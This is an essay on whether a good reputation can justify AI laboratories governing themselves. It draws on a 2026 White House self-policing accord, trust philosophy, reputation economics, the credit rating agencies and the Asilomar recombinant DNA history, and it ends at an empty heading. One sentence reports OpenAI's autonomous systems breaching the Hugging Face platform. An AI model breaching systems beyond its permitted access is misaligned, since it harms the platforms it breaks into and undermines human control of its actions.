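# Whether institutional reputation can justify self-governance of dangerous AI research

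## The argument from a good name to light oversight

Laboratories, companies and whole professions that do dangerous work have often asked to supervise themselves. They usually argue that they are leaders in their field, with a good record and a reputation to protect. Donald Trump made that case for the American AI industry on 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch with leaders of its largest companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Several of them had signed a voluntary accord on safety, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the executives "the most brilliant people in the world", as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger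 safety measures*. According to inSüdthüringen's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, he also said they would not let something go wrong because their companies were at stake.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, soon rejected the idea. In an interview covered in International Business Times' *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane'*, he called relying on the industry to regulate itself "just insane" and compared it to having no Food and Drug Administration to review medicines. The dispute is much older than AI. Biologists, aircraft makers, chemical companies and nuclear operators have had it with their critics, and what happened to them is evidence about how far a good reputation can justify light oversight.

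### Reputation and trustworthiness

An institution's reputation is what outsiders believe about its competence, honesty and care, while its trustworthiness is how competent, honest and careful it actually is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust makes the same distinction, describing trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed. Investors, including professionals, handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine made the opposite mistake and risked measles for their own and other people's children. More trust would have helped the parents but hurt the investors, so more trust cannot be the goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill wrote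 that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

Deciding whom to trust is hard, and reputation helps less than one might hope. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Those figures measure attitudes to two professions, which doesn't help anyone judge a particular doctor. She also rejects the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. A more basic problem is that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because an obviously false promise deceives nobody. A careful laboratory and a careless one with a good press office may therefore look much the same to outsiders, and they will look most alike where the work is hardest for outsiders to follow.

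Reputation still has some value as evidence. A shopper who knows nothing about computers can sensibly go by the brand name and the guarantee, and O'Neill grants that relying on such indirect signs is fallible but not stupid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be justified even when the trusted party turns out not to deserve it. Whether people were foolish to trust an institution that caused a disaster depends on what they could have known beforehand.

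### Who governs, and what counts as outside

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. An AI model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them. Research on dangerous viruses is also dual-use, with the added risk of an accident.

Under self-governance, the people who do the risky work set the safety rules, judge whether they have met them and decide what happens as a result. External oversight means checks by a body that the organisation does not control and that can obtain information or stop the work. An outside panel that sees only what the organisation chooses to send does not qualify, nor does a well-informed committee whose members the organisation can dismiss at will.

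Checks by rival companies are a borderline case of external oversight. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Elon Musk described the White House arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than companies assessing only their own. It is better, but competitors may share an interest in lenient assessments, and they are not external overseers in the sense used here unless they can demand records or halt one another's work.

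### The argument in premises

Its advocates rarely set the argument out in full. Assembled from its parts, it runs:

1. The institution has a good reputation for competence, honesty and care.
2. That reputation is good evidence that it will be careful in future.
3. External oversight would add little safety, or would cost more than the added safety is worth.
4. Therefore the institution should govern itself.

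It is easy to find out whether an institution is well regarded. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to establish, and they are less independent than they look. O'Neill supports audit because, done well, it can reveal who is trustworthy. A government that drops oversight because it accepts premise 2 also stops collecting the evidence that would show whether premise 2 is still true.

Premise 3 is a comparison, and a little arithmetic shows how much of it depends on reputation. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that the institution, left alone, causes a serious accident. Let *d* be the share of such accidents that outside checking would prevent, *H* the harm one of them does, and *c* the yearly cost of checking, delays to useful work included. On expected cost alone, oversight is worth having when

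*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

In the formula, a laboratory's good name is evidence only about *p*, the chance of an accident in a given year. Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and that checking would prevent half of such accidents and cost $10 million a year. Checking is then worth the money whenever *p* is above one in 500. A person might reasonably believe on reputation alone that a famous laboratory is unlikely to have a disaster this year, but would need far better evidence to believe that the chance is below one in 500. If the harm were $1 trillion, the threshold would drop to one in 50,000.

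By the same formula, oversight is not worthwhile even for an institution that is not well regarded if outsiders understand so little that *d* is close to zero, or if their interference is ruinously expensive. That is why people who argue for self-governance focus so much on expertise and cost, neither of which depends on good character.

### Five grounds for premises 2 and 3

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for leaving experts to themselves in *The Republic of Science* (1962), which compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers finish the puzzle fastest when they work in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that someone else's move has made possible. If one person directs every move, the group becomes no more effective than that person. No scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but each can judge the fields next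 to their own, and these overlapping judgments form a network that holds astronomy and medicine to comparable standards. Polanyi therefore describes authority in science as "established between scientists, not above them".

Polanyi lists three criteria by which scientists judge one another's work: plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, systematic importance and the interest of the subject) and originality. None of these covers harm to people outside the laboratory, so a profession can be very good at catching bad results and still have no settled habit of catching dangerous procedures. Polanyi also recalls a BBC programme in January 1945 on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity. Within months, as he tells it, the atomic bomb had become one. He meant the story to show that nobody can steer research towards useful ends, but it shows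 equally well that eminent people can fail to foresee a harmful use.

Jade Leung, a researcher in AI governance, applied the appeal to expertise to companies in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. She argued that AI laboratories see where the technology is heading in real time, while governments write rules that treat it as static. She said that because governments lack their own experts, they tend either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late. Both sides accept much of this. Gates, who wants government safeguards, also says that governments lack the technical expertise they once built up around nuclear weapons. But a shortage of experts is a reason for governments to hire some or make companies share what they know, and it is not evidence that companies will use their knowledge carefully.

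Trump's main reason for confidence was that an institution has a stake in its own name, and Leung gives a fuller version of this argument. She assumes that companies pursue profit. When Google, Amazon and Microsoft developed or deployed AI in ways that offended the public or their own employees, they risked losing customers and staff, and they responded. A company building very powerful AI also needs functioning markets and a stable society to sell into. But Leung acknowledged that public pressure works only if it affects profits, and she told a questioner that some companies do not care much about these issues and get away with it. Economists have studied how far fear for its name makes a company careful, and their answer depends heavily on what customers can observe.

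An institution under scrutiny will perhaps most naturally appeal to its clean record, arguing that it has done this for years and nobody has been hurt. Leung's examples of past voluntary governance are related, but they show industries acting before governments did, not operating without accidents. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening their customers' orders for malicious purposes, and US policy followed a couple of years after most American suppliers were doing so. IBM and others did early work on encryption that later became an American standard. Because public standards followed in both cases, the examples support letting companies act first but give little support for leaving oversight to them alone. AI companies could hardly claim a clean record at the White House meeting, which followed a run of incidents that Arab News' *Trump hails 'morally binding' AI self-regulation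 pledge* traces back to July, when OpenAI's autonomous systems breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Character, or mission, is the most personal of the grounds. A member of Leung's audience objected that AI laboratories are not democratic institutions and might not share the public's sense of right and wrong. She replied that only a handful of laboratories really mattered, that a couple of founders had been public and consistent about their views, and that there was some hope that the most important laboratories were thinking "in quite aligned ways". She then admitted that she had not worked out what recourse anyone would have if they were not. This gap is serious because founders retire, sell their shares and change their minds, and an outsider who trusted the founder has no power over the successor. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California,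 made a similar point about the accord, telling NEPM that it was crucial to ensure that the laboratories' intentions match the interests of the American public.

The remaining consideration is the burden that outside oversight imposes. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. According to Eastland, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has called outside assessments of models "pseudoscience"; if Sacks were right, *d* in the formula above would be near zero. O'Neill, who does not want to abolish audit, offers better evidence of the burden. She describes systems of accountability as "rather expensive beasts" and gives the example of British schools, where targets and league tables meant to measure teaching created incentives strong enough to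 distort it.

Polanyi went furthest, predicting that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". As evidence he cited a 1945 attempt to have the Royal Society list neglected subjects so that British universities could balance their research. He sat through the chemistry committee's discussions, found its list vague and trivial, and saw the scheme fade within a year or so. But he was objecting to outsiders choosing research problems, and a safety inspector who asks how a laboratory stores its pathogens doesn't do that. Polanyi accepted that outsiders could stop research, even whole branches of it, but denied that they could shape it. He also expressly excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and much of the most dangerous work is done there. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence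 on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need to be more moderate.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts all five grounds still has to say what conclusion they support. The strongest is that there should be no external oversight. Trump's remark "They're going to police themselves", quoted by Arab News, sounds like this, although the accord he was describing provides for outside auditors and leaves room for later legislation.

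A more modest conclusion is that a good reputation justifies lighter oversight. A regulator accepts only this conclusion if it inspects a well-regarded firm less often than other firms but keeps the power to return unannounced. One reader responding online to Leung's talk pointed out that regulation need not mean a mass of strict rules. The state can set the required outcome and let companies choose their methods, provided they can show that they have taken suitable precautions. This kind of oversight avoids much of the supposed burden of involving outsiders.

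The most modest conclusion is that the institution should have a say in writing the rules. Leung's position is closest to this, though her argument that companies are better placed than governments to lead is easily mistaken for a case against government oversight. She wanted laboratories to lead the early stages, but she also said that they were not sufficient on their own, that they cannot pass laws, and that monitoring compliance well often requires a third party. She hoped for an arrangement that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

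These conclusions need very different amounts of support. Expertise alone can justify a role in drafting the rules, so even a company that nobody trusts may deserve one. Lighter inspection requires that reputation distinguish careful firms from careless ones reasonably well, and that someone be able to notice when a firm no longer deserves its reputation. Abolishing oversight requires premises 2 and 3 to remain true for as long as the arrangement lasts, through changes of management and bad financial years, even though no outsider could find out if they stopped being true. The usual mistake is to offer evidence that an institution should help draft the rules, then conclude that nobody needs to inspect it.

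The first question about each institution in the cases that follow is what the trust in it rested on, since a founder's character and a decade without accidents can prove unreliable for quite different reasons. The second is whether anyone outside the institution had the right to see its records and the knowledge to understand them. The third is who could stop the work, and whether that person's job or budget depended on letting it continue.

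## Whether a good name makes an institution careful, and what a clean record proves

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a company's fear of losing its good name will keep it honest. They imagined a market in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers care only about money, so any good conduct must come from reputation.

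### What a seller loses by cheating

A customer in this market cannot judge a product's quality before buying it, so a seller can charge for a good product, deliver a cheap one and keep the difference. Klein and Leffler assume that customers talk freely to one another, so the seller can do this only once. By the next round of purchases, everyone knows about the fraud and nobody will trust that seller's promises again.

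One might expect that threat to be enough, but Klein and Leffler showed that it isn't. In a fully competitive market the price falls until it just covers the cost of good work, so an honest seller earns no more than it could earn elsewhere. Losing its customers costs it nothing, and it cheats. It will stay honest only if customers pay more than good work costs and go on paying it, so that the seller has a stream of extra income to lose. Call this yearly premium *π* and the interest rate *r*. A premium that continues indefinitely is worth *π*/*r* today, and the seller keeps quality up as long as

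*G* < *π* / *r*,

where *G* is the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, a premium of $1 billion a year is worth $20 billion, and the seller will turn down any fraud that would bring in less than that.

Klein and Leffler call the premium "protection money" that customers pay to make sellers keep their promises. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because they were trusted with precious metals. Advertising and expensive shopfronts can serve a similar purpose. They would be worth little to a company that had lost its good reputation, so customers can treat them as a kind of collateral.

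Alan Greenspan (2004), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in the speech *Capitalizing reputation* that nineteenth-century bankers who reliably exchanged their banknotes for gold or silver could issue large quantities of notes that paid no interest. Their good name let them borrow from the public for free, so they had every reason to protect it. After a run of corporate scandals, Greenspan wanted the guilty punished and some outdated rules revised, but he warned that rewriting rules that had worked could do collateral damage, and held that "rules cannot substitute for character".

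### From shoddy goods to accidents

Klein and Leffler wrote about sellers who cheat on purpose. An institution that does dangerous work more often has to decide whether to pay for a precaution against an accident that will probably never happen. Their reasoning carries over with a few changes. Let *c* be the cost of the precaution and Δ*p* the amount by which it lowers the chance of an accident. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders trace an accident to the firm, and *V* the firm's reputational stake, meaning the future income it would lose if its name were ruined. A firm that cares only about its income buys the precaution if

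*c* < Δ*p* × *q* × *V*.

For society as a whole the precaution is worth buying if

*c* < Δ*p* × *H*,

where *H* is the total harm that the accident would do, to whomever it happens.

Suppose that a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, outsiders would trace it to the firm half the time, and the firm's name is worth $20 billion. The precaution is then worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $10 million to the firm and 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion to society. A firm with no malice and a correct estimate of the odds would still decline the precaution, even though its benefit to society is twenty times its cost.

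Δ*p* cancels out of this comparison, so the firm's incentive as a share of society's is *qV*/*H*, which is 1% in the example. Even if outsiders could trace every disaster, the firm would pay only up to $20 million for the precaution, which is still too little. At the original odds of discovery, the firm would buy the precaution only if its reputation were worth more than $100 billion. Trump's argument that AI executives will be careful because their companies are at stake is a claim about *V*. It may be true, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and *H* can exceed that amount. Lawsuits have the same limit, since a bankrupt company cannot pay for the rest of the damage.

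### Hidden conduct, rivalry and short horizons

Klein and Leffler assumed that every customer soon hears of every fraud, and noted that forgetful or ill-informed customers would make cheating more profitable. Accidents can be much harder to trace than bad goods. An escaped laboratory infection, for instance, may look like a natural outbreak. If *q* in the example fell from one half to one twentieth, the firm would pay at most $1 million for the precaution, down from $10 million.

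A firm that fears for its reputation also has a reason to hide accidents. Its expected loss from an accident is the chance of the accident times *q*, the chance of discovery, times *V*, so halving the chance of discovery saves the firm as much as halving the chance of the accident. A firm that cares about its reputation but not about safety will therefore spend its money on lawyers and confidentiality agreements if they cost less than better containment.

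When outsiders cannot tell which company was at fault, they may blame the whole industry, so careful companies share the loss caused by a careless competitor. That gives companies a reason to watch one another, as chemical manufacturers committed to doing in their joint programme, Responsible Care.

Competition can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. Customers can punish a firm only if they can buy elsewhere, so a monopolist may have less to fear from a scandal than a company with good competitors. But price competition erodes the premium that makes honesty profitable. A race to be first also adds the cost of delay to *c*. If a $50 million test holds up a product for a month and loses $200 million in sales, the precaution costs $250 million.

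The incentive depends on how long a decision-maker expects to benefit, because all of the reward lies in the future. A premium of $1 billion a year is worth $20 billion at 5% interest to an owner who expects to collect it forever. An executive who plans to leave in three years, and cares only about income until then, would value it at about $2.7 billion and would pay at most $1.4 million for the precaution in the example. In Klein and Leffler's extreme case, everyone knows when a firm will close, so it will cheat in its last period because it has no future sales to protect. Customers foresee this and stop paying the premium, which removes the reason for honesty in the period before, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this collapse. A firm that expects its market to grow, as AI companies generally do, also has more to lose and needs a smaller premium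 to stay honest.

### Where a good name does work

Defenders of reputation can reply that a trillion-dollar accident is a strange test, because most harms are smaller and reputation gives a strong incentive to prevent many of them. Suppose that an outbreak of food poisoning at a popular restaurant does $200,000 of harm to diners, and costs the restaurant $1 million in future profit if they trace it to the food. If they do so only half the time, the owner expects to lose $500,000 per outbreak, two and a half times the harm done, and so has reason to be more careful than the harm alone would justify.

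Frequent sales help too. A busy kitchen serves thousands of meals a month, so falling standards soon show, and regular customers can punish the restaurant within weeks. Klein and Leffler also conclude that cheating is less of a problem when buyers can judge more of the quality before buying and when they buy more often.

Customers need not all be experts for a firm to keep quality up. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a theoretical paper that builds on Klein and Leffler's model, identifies other reasons for it to do so. A firm may not want to lose the few buyers who can recognise good work, or the ordinary buyers who sometimes notice a flaw. A legal penalty too small to make fraud unprofitable may also tip a firm towards honest work at a high price. These effects can arise even when the firm has no future profits to protect, so they are separate from the effect of reputation and add to it.

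An AI company faces this kind of discipline every day, because users notice when a model gives wrong answers or stops working and can quickly switch to a competitor. But they learn almost nothing about how well the company protects the model from theft or how thoroughly it tests for dangerous abilities. Airliner crashes, including Boeing's, are highly visible, but they are rare enough that a manufacturer could cut corners for years before one happened.

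### Users who trust and users who check

Users could make up for some of this by checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when users must spend resources to check an AI developer. It defines trust as checking less often, which is observable. Developers in the model choose between safe systems, which cost more to build, and unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and some check after every round and leave a developer that proves unsafe. Two other groups change their behaviour with experience: one checks only occasionally after seeing several safe rounds in a row, and the other does so after seeing several unsafe ones.

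Users who check on a developer can make unsafe development less profitable than safe development. In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 units per round from each user who adopts its product, minus 0.5 for safety if the product is safe or a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. A user who always trusts is therefore worth 3.5 per round to a safe developer and 3.9 to an unsafe one. A user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, so that developer averages only 0.39 per round. These numbers imply that, if everyone at least tries the product, unsafe development is more profitable only when fewer than about one user in nine checks.

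A small minority of vigilant users can thus protect the rest, but the minority is hard to maintain. Checking costs money, and when developers are behaving well, users who don't check do better than those who do. As fewer users check, unsafe development becomes profitable again. In one set of simulations, all developers became safe when checking was cheap. At a checking cost of 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product is worth to a user, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and the users then abandoned the technology.

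Bashir and colleagues found three states in which such a market can settle: nobody adopts unsafe products, everybody adopts unsafe products, or everybody adopts safe ones. Universal adoption of safe products is stable only if the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety. Universal adoption of unsafe products is stable if the penalty is smaller than that cost and the unsafe product still benefits its user. That benefit matters for dangerous AI because, if a model helps its user and the risk falls mainly on strangers, the user has no selfish reason to stop using it.

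Penalties and low checking costs can partly substitute for each other. When checking cost little, the simulated developers became safe even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. In another version of the simulation, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying successful neighbours. When they experimented often, 56% of developers remained safe even at a checking cost of 2, because experimentation kept several kinds of user in the market.

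The model uses no data on real users or companies. Its users and developers mix at random, its regulator is a fixed penalty, and it leaves out incidents that people can see only in part. In the model, a user who pays for a check learns the truth. Real customers cannot buy that certainty about a developer's security or unpublished test results, so the model probably overstates how well reputation works for the most serious risks.

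### Admired companies that broke the law

*Why "good" firms do bad things*, a 2010 study of large American manufacturers by Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, did not find that admired and successful companies broke the law less often than others. One would expect them to do so if a valuable name made companies careful. The study followed 194 companies in the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 1999 and found 469 incidents of illegality, according to the Law Department Management Blog's *Corporate illegality increases law department workload*. Of these, 162 were environmental violations, 124 were false claims, 96 were fraud-related and 87 were anti-competitive.

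Mishina and colleagues found that exceeding either its own aspirations or outsiders' expectations made a company more likely to act illegally. The effect of exceeding outsiders' expectations was stronger for more prominent companies. The researchers explain the results by loss aversion and hubris. Managers of a company that has done very well dread falling short next time, and they may come to think that they can get away with things. They may risk the company's reputation for honesty to protect its reputation for success.

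Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’* reports that the study counted companies as prominent if they appeared on *Fortune* magazine's yearly list of the most admired companies, and that these companies committed 382 of the 469 incidents (81%). That figure means little unless we know what share of the sample was on the list. Admired companies may also be larger, with more factories where something can go wrong, and the researchers found incidents partly by searching newspapers, which cover famous companies more. The comparison with expectations is better evidence than the raw count, but it still includes only offences that were discovered, most of which were nothing like a catastrophic accident. The study gives good reason to doubt that admiration and success make a company law-abiding, but much weaker reason to think that admired companies are worse than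 obscure ones.

### The credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, with AAA the highest grade. An agency sells little besides opinions that investors must trust, so concern for its reputation should make it more careful than almost any other business. The president of Standard & Poor's (S&P) made this argument in 1998 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, writing that no single fee could be important enough to put the agency's future business at risk. Within days, the head of a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, wrote to the regulator to object that companies selling bonds also pay for the ratings, which makes it hard to tell them unwelcome truths.

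The mortgage boom tested both views. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In a 2010 statement released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said that the three largest agencies' yearly revenues had risen from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly through rating complex securities. S&P's president had been right that no single fee was worth the risk, but the agencies were tempted by a whole line of business that honest ratings would have shrunk.

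More than 90% of the AAA ratings that agencies gave to pools of mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk, as Truthout reported. Ignorance explains only part of this, because a Senate subcommittee released internal documents after a two-year investigation which, according to Insurance Journal (2011), showed that Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market. The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concluded that accurate ratings of high-risk securities were not in either agency's short-term economic interest. It called the inflated AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis", as quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also heavily blamed the agencies, although Rusch notes that four members dissented from the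 final report.

Investors did punish Moody's, whose shares lost 70% of their value, but by then the securities were in portfolios around the world. An earlier embarrassment had done the agencies little lasting damage. All three had rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001. They blamed false information from Enron, and their revenue boomed afterwards.

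A believer in reputation could answer that the rating agencies never faced a free market. US regulations gave official weight to the ratings of a few recognised agencies, which limited investors' freedom to take their business elsewhere. Greenspan had argued in 2004 that government guarantees of this general kind had reduced the market value of trust. This objection is partly right, and it makes the agencies an imperfect test of reputation alone. But powerful AI companies also have few competitors and large government customers, so they would be an imperfect test too.

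Greenspan himself gave up part of the theory on 23 October 2008, when he testified before a House committee. He said that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders, "myself especially", were "in a state of shocked disbelief", according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress. He said he had made a mistake in presuming that banks were best placed to protect their own shareholders. He had believed this partly because, in his experience, a bank's loan officers knew far more about their borrowers than the best regulators at the Federal Reserve did. That may well have been true, but he now explained that many lenders sold their mortgages on so quickly that they had no incentive to ask whether the loans were sound.

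When asked whether he had been wrong to oppose regulation, Greenspan answered only "Partially", and he maintained that most derivatives markets were working well. Greenspan (2010) described both a collapse of private surveillance and a failure of the global regulatory system. Christopher Cox, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had run a voluntary scheme for supervising the largest investment banks. He told the same House hearing that "voluntary regulation of financial conglomerates does not work".

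### What a clean record proves

Greenspan told the committee he was shocked because for "40 years or more" he had seen considerable evidence that his view of markets worked exceptionally well. Institutions that ask for trust often point to a similar record, and it is simple to work out how much such a record can prove.

Suppose that an activity carries the same unknown chance *p* of an accident every time, and that one occasion does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* occasions without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

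(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty.

After 100 clean trials, then, the risk could still be as high as 3% a trial. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. After forty years without a financial crisis, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as about 7%, or one every fourteen years on average. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, outside checking was worth its cost unless the yearly chance of an accident was below one in 500. A laboratory would need about 1,500 accident-free years to show from its record alone that its risk was that low.

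The actual risk may be far lower than this bound. Engineers can often show that a system is safe without a centuries-long record, by testing its parts, running drills and studying near misses. Pooling the records of many laboratories also helps, though the result describes the average laboratory and may be wrong about any particular one. Most of this better evidence is in the institution's own files, so outsiders who want to rely on it need the right to read them.

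The upper bound also depends on people noticing and reporting every accident. If they report only half, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*. An institution that governs itself usually records its own accidents, so its clean record may be due as much to missed or unreported accidents as to care.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the risk stays the same. Greenspan told the committee that banks' risk models had generally used data from only the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". The models might have described those decades accurately and still been useless when house prices fell. More data from those years would have made the bankers more confident without reducing their risk.

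AI developers have this problem with every new generation of models. Suppose a company has released ten models without a disaster. Even if every release had carried the same risk, the record would be compatible with a 26% chance of disaster per release. But the eleventh model is more capable, and the first ten may have done no serious harm because they were not able to, however well or badly the company guarded them. In that case, a careless company would have the same clean record as a careful one.

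## Recombinant DNA: scientists write their own rules

In 1973 molecular biologists had no safety record with recombinant DNA, the technique that was about to transform their field. The public could judge them only by their conduct. They raised the alarm about their experiments themselves, then stopped doing the most worrying ones. Many scientists still treat the episode as proof that a profession can govern itself.

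### Gene splicing and what people feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at specific points, and one of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut in the same way. A researcher can use EcoRI to splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the toad gene as it multiplies. Microbes engineered this way now make insulin.

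The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object that escaped bacteria might carry cancer genes into people. Berg consulted colleagues and shelved the *E. coli* step in the autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for much of the controversy.

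Other biologists worried that harmless microbes might acquire toxins or resistance to antibiotics. They had some reason to worry, because researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth with only a cotton plug as a barrier, and many had little training in handling germs that cause disease. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work and no share in the fame.

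### The moratorium

That June, Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, reproduced by NIH (2022), they conceded that nobody had established a hazard but wrote that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered".

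The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which published its recommendations in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The scientists' first act of self-governance also included asking the NIH, the government agency that was the main funder of the work, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

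As far as anybody knows, everyone observed the moratorium, which is impressive because the experiments were exciting, technically easy and legal. But the pause lasted only about seven months. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, reports that the committee had also kept the list of forbidden experiments short, partly so that other scientists would accept it.

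Earlier, Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, had worried about sharing hybrid viruses with other laboratories, and Watson threatened to find ways to force him to hand them over. The NIH then began asking recipients to sign a memorandum promising precautions, but Fredrickson records that a number of them did not keep that promise.

### Asilomar, February 1975

Berg had the final say on the guest list for the meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. He invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. A few lawyers came to speak, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

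David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding human genetic engineering and the use of the new techniques in weapons from discussion. Science for the People, an activist group, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The signatories were themselves biologists, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

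On the last evening, the lawyers explained what might happen to a scientist whose microbe hurt somebody. Roger Dworkin described negligence and strict liability, and mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement and put it to a vote shortly before lunch. Four or five people opposed it, among them Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, and Cohen, who objected that he could not support a statement without seeing the wording. The organisers edited the text again afterwards, and some participants disliked the result.

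The statement matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment: minimal, low, moderate or high. Physical containment meant laboratory practices and equipment that kept organisms in. Biological containment, which Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, meant working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the lab. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the scientists agreed to put off a few experiments.

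### Turning a show of hands into a rule

The NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. They graded physical containment from P1, which required little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind built for the deadliest germs.

The Guidelines also required each institution to have its own biohazards committee. These were the first institutional biosafety committees, whose later record has been uneven. A 1978 revision gave them their present name and required that at least a fifth of the members have no connection with the institution. The institution still chose the members, so oversight was not fully external, but a few outsiders could see what was going on.

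By then the argument had spread well beyond biology. Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which halted the riskier experiments in the summer of 1976 and appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some precautions beyond the NIH's, and the council agreed early in 1977. The fear that lay people would panic was not borne out in Cambridge. Greater Boston later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and the historian Robin Scheffler has traced how these debates affected it, as announced in MIT's *New Article by Prof. Robin Scheffler* (2025).

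Congress debated several bills. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission separate from the NIH, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend federal safety rules to private companies, which the Guidelines did not bind. Neither bill became law. Trust in scientists may have been only part of the reason. Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw it might make money. Evidence of safety was also growing, and at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth experts dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous gut pathogen.

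The NIH first loosened the rules substantially at the end of 1978 and kept loosening them afterward. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that most such experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them. The rules largely went away because the scientists who wrote them had planned from the start to revise them as evidence came in. This is a counterexample to the frequent warning from critics of oversight that rules, once made, never go away.

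### What stood behind the promise

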